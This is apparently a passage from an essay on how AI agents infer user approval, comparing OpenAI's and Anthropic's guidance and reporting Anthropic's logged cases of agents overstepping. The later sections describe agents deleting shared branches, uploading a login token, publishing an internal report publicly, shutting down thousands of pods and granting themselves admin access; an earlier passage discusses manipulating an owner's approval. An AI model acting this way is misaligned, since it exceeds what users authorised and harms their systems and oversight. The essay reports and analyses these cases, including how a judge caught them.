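Both companies still need hypothetical approval, because no scope lists everything. When uncertainty remains, OpenAI tells the model to make reasonable assumptions that would be acceptable in all plausible scenarios. The model should generally assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would. This will serve most users well and save them many trivial questions. But the widow would mind losing a bucket of old bathwater, even though most people wouldn't. An agent that relies on this assumption will pour it away unless it knows that about her.

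Anthropic uses hypothetical approval to judge how its models influence people. If Claude expects that someone would be upset to learn how it tried to influence them, it should treat this as a warning sign of manipulation. Actual approval can miss such manipulation. A robot may get its owner's sincere approval by persuading them that a broken vase was already cracked, but it couldn't expect that approval if the owner knew what it was doing. As with Christiano's predicted objections, an AI also gains nothing under this test by hiding what it does.

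When an agent relies on hypothetical approval, nobody can check what the user would have said, whereas an actual prompt leaves a record of the answer. An agent trying to finish its task also has a reason to assume the user would have said yes. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as the documents describe.

The documents also limit whose answer counts. Anthropic distinguishes principals, whose instructions its models should follow, from other people, whose interests they should consider. OpenAI asks for little disruption to non-users. Both sets of rules therefore call for considering a pedestrian whom a self-driving car might splash, but not for asking the pedestrian's permission.

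### Agents that went beyond what users had authorised

Anthropic keeps a log of cases in which its agents overstepped. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches on a shared server, another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes all of them to the agent being overeager to help and taking initiative that the user hadn't intended.

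In August 2026, Anthropic described three more cases, in which auto mode stopped the agent in time. In one, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The user had approved sharing the report, but only inside the company. Approving a goal doesn't mean approving every way of reaching it, and a user who approved the original plan would have had no reason to think about public websites.

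During a long session, another agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which a cluster runs its programs. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. The scale alone was a good reason to stop and ask, so an ordinary impact penalty might also have caught this case.

The last agent had to set up read-only access to billing information, but it chose a role that would have given full administrative control of the account. The billing pages would have opened as requested, so a user who judged the work by its result would probably have approved it. The extra access could have let someone do harm later. AUP would in principle penalise an agent for gaining such power for itself, but wouldn't necessarily penalise it for giving that power to someone else. The judge caught the problem by comparing the access the user had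 asked for with the access the role would grant.

Anthropic chose these three examples to show auto mode working, and doesn't describe the cases auto mode missed in the same detail. The examples do show that capable agents still propose actions well outside what their users have agreed to, even while working on legitimate tasks. In all three, once the judge had stopped it, the agent either found a safer way or checked with the user.
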